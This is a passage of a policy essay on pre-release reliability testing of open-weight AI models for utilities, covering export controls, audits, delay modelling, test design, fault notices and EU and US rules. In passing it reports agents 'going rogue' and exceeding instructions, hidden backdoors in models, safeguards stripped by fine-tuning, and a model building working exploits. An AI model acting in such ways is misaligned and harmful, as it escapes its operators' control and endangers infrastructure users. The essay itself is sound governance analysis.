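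They also explain why voluntary decisions are not enough. One company can judge a type of model too dangerous to publish while another releases an equivalent one with hardly any evaluation. Meta published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Wilson and Hine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance* by comparing how four policies would affect transparency, technical progress, the distribution of power, Chinese misuse of American models, hidden backdoors in Chinese models, and the balance between the two countries. The middle column below gives their verdicts. The last column shows how each policy would affect an honest user's errors, which their six criteria don't include.

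| Policy | Wilson and Hine's verdict | Effect on honest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on all open model components going to China | Probably counterproductive: very disruptive for specialised applications, with limited effect on Chinese misuse and none on domestic misuse | Almost none for domestic users |
| Developers assess each foundation model before opening it, and independent auditors check the assessment | More reasonable: less disruptive, and covers domestic misuse | Useful if the assessment covers reliability |
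| Suppliers of government AI audit the open-source components they build on | Helpful, but information may be missing and the results would usually stay private | Useful in government systems |
| The government pays for a public collection of audits of popular open models | A valuable public good, if auditors can trace components and have the resources | Useful to any operator who reads it |

The export control is the weakest option because it would require checks on every user of every open model, and its benefit is uncertain. Wilson and Hine point out that a Chinese lab gains less from an open model if it can already distill a closed one. They prefer a policy that would let a developer publish one model without conditions but ask for, say, a university email address before sharing the full version of one useful for weapons chemistry.

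The public collection of audits looks most promising for utilities, although Wilson and Hine designed it to find backdoors. A water company could look up the model it is considering, and auditors could include a Chinese model without its developer's permission.

### Whom a delay would hold back

A release decision is often about when to publish. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the choice between keeping a model under controlled access, giving selected defenders an early copy before everyone gets it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Commey scores each policy by its total value to society:

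W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b and H are the flows of benefits and harm at time t. The factor e^(−ρt) gives less weight to later years, and the integral sums over all future time. I is a one-time cost, which for open weights reflects that nobody can take the copies back. H depends on how much more capable attackers are than defenders and on how much harm casual misusers do.

If the developer withholds the model, attackers and defenders look for substitutes. They might build their own model, steal the weights or use a foreign release. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant rate, λ per year, so it waits 1/λ years on average. The chance that a group would still have no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). The capability that release has added for that group by then, compared with withholding, is q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the group.

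Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 a year for scattered defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both, the formula gives these results.

| Time since release | Added for attackers (share of q) | Added for defenders (share of q) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 84% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
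| 3 years | 6% | 12% |

Withholding therefore hinders defenders more than capable attackers whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. That doesn't settle whether to release, because a casual criminal who can't find a substitute gains almost the full q from release, and the cost I may be large. Each of the four policies is best under some assumptions, and the results depend strongly on the input ranges Commey allows.

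The model also assumes that a developer keeps to its announced plan, that the groups search independently at constant rates, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. Independence is the hardest of these to accept, because when Moonshot publishes a strong model, everyone gets a substitute on the same day. If an equivalent open model appears after three months on average, as Raschka's figure suggests, withholding one model makes a difference of only about 2 percent of q for either group a year later. With an average wait of six months, the difference is about 14 percent of q.

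Commey counts local control and resilience among the benefits of open weights, but has no separate term for the mistakes an open model makes for an honest user. A delay before release is still useful for finding those mistakes. On 23 October, the day Kimi K3.1 Pro became available as a hosted service, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the weights were promised for 4 November. If a service handles a million requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 100,000 will occur about 120 times in those 12 days. Someone still has to recognise it, and requests from programmers may never trigger a fault that affects grid operators. A hosted trial would also miss faults like Kimi K2's broken tool calls, which appeared only on other companies' servers. The developer could find those by giving a few hosts and utilities an early copy of the model.

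### What a reliability test would contain

Most proposals for testing before release are about misuse. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to specify which attackers they are considering, using six attributes that include technical skill, money and time. That scheme does not cover a dispatcher who needs the model to identify the right breaker. Moonshot addressed misuse before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro by measuring the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reducing it, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Özcan and colleagues come closer to addressing technical failure when they warn that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

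A release test for reliability should start with the adaptations users are likely to make. The developer, or preferably an outside tester, would compress the model to 8 and 4 bits, fine-tune it on harmless data, run it on the most popular server programs, and give every version the same tasks. CAISI did a small part of this when it checked that a compressed GLM-5.2 matched the developer's published scores.

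Testing both versions on the same tasks makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the original model fails 36 of 3,000 tasks and the 4-bit version fails 54. The difference is only 0.6 percentage points, but the error rate has risen by half. Suppose also that the 4-bit version failed 24 tasks that the original passed, and passed 6 that the original failed. A split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 700 tests.

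The developer should also state the limits of use that its tests support. A useful statement would give the longest task the testers tried without human supervision, the languages and tools they used, and the kinds of equipment they left out. A warning such as "not for critical systems" is too vague, because it lets the developer avoid responsibility without giving a utility any useful information.

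Failure rates should be reported with the number of trials and the seriousness of the errors. If a model scores 98 percent, the other 2 percent could be badly formatted answers or orders to energise a line that people are working on. Short and long tasks should have separate rates, since users will probably give the model longer tasks than the testers did.

After release, the developer would publish fault notices that identify the affected files by checksum, so that operators' software can look for them automatically. OpenAI has started something similar for its agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework. A notice about an open model would also need to include what users can do until they install a correction.

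Fault notices can also help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes to build working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A notice describing a hidden trigger could be just as useful to an attacker, because utilities take months to make changes. The developer could warn operators privately first, but only those that have registered. Ordinary errors, such as confusing two similar labels, are much safer to publish immediately.

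Finally, the developer would promise to issue corrections for a stated period. Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro roughly 100 days apart. At that pace, supporting every version for five years would mean maintaining about 18 at once, which no developer is likely to do. The developer could instead choose one version every year or two for long-term support, as operating system makers do, and advise plants to use it.

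### What developers have to do now

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to document their models, tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under a genuinely open licence are exempt from the first two duties. That exemption removes the information a utility would most want, although the developer still has to publish some details of the model's design and use. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence requires some large companies to sign a separate agreement.

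The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American export rule. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens falls a little below the Act's threshold. Developers of models above it have to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, which can include major disruption of critical infrastructure.

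A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to users. The main risks it covers are weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. An agent that exceeds its instructions could fall under loss of control, but an assistant that misreads a breaker label would not.

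American requirements are lighter. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they manage risks, according to Zhang. The federal government's voluntary review for cyber risk covered certain closed models but, as of August, reportedly left out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments, so it does not legally require anyone to test an open model before publishing it.

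### Objections to testing before release

Tests before release are more useful for checking reliability than for preventing misuse. A utility doesn't want to defeat a model's safeguards and will run the version that passed, provided that the test covered the compression and fine-tuning it needs. A criminal will run an altered version whatever the original scored. Critics say the tests are pointless because users can strip out safeguards in minutes. Mark MacCarthy replies in Tech Policy Press that people can remove protections from closed models too, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave the protections out.

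Irreversibility alone is a weak reason to withhold an open model over ordinary errors if operators hear of faults and can afford to retest. Honest operators usually want corrections, so under those conditions a notice achieves much of what a recall would. Some people still conclude that developers should withhold any model they can't prove safe, because release is irreversible. AISI says that open release permanently removes the ability to monitor or withdraw a model. This loss is worst for dangerous abilities, because the people most determined to abuse a model will keep the dangerous version. Irreversibility is a stronger reason to withhold a model where one early error could be catastrophic, but a general-purpose model shouldn't have control there anyway.

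Foreign developers are harder to regulate, because an American law can't make a company like Moonshot test a model before publishing it. MacCarthy would make testing a condition of access to the US market, enforced through the big cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face, and would seek an agreement with China on narrow technical risks. Some people would get around a ban on untested models, and it wouldn't affect copies already in plants abroad. Reliability is easier to address, because anyone can test public weights. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 on its own servers within about a month of the model's release. A government could test every popular open model on infrastructure tasks and publish the results, and utilities could refuse to buy products built on models that did badly or had no results.

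Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body that could do such work. According to Import AI (2026), it would develop tests for frontier models under federal oversight, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority supervises American stockbrokers. Hassabis wants it to test for new capabilities, so its task would have to expand to include reliability.

The cost to small labs is a fair concern, though running the tests is the cheaper part. In AISI's trials, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 for each hacking task that it and a comparable Claude model both solved every time. At that price, running 3,000 tasks would cost roughly $18,000, and testing the original model and four adapted versions would cost about $92,000. Writing realistic tasks and checking the answers would cost far more, especially for power grids, where few people have the expertise and the records. If a public body paid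 for that work once, every developer could use it. A university that publishes a small research model could skip the test and say so, and a utility would then know it had only its own evidence to rely on.
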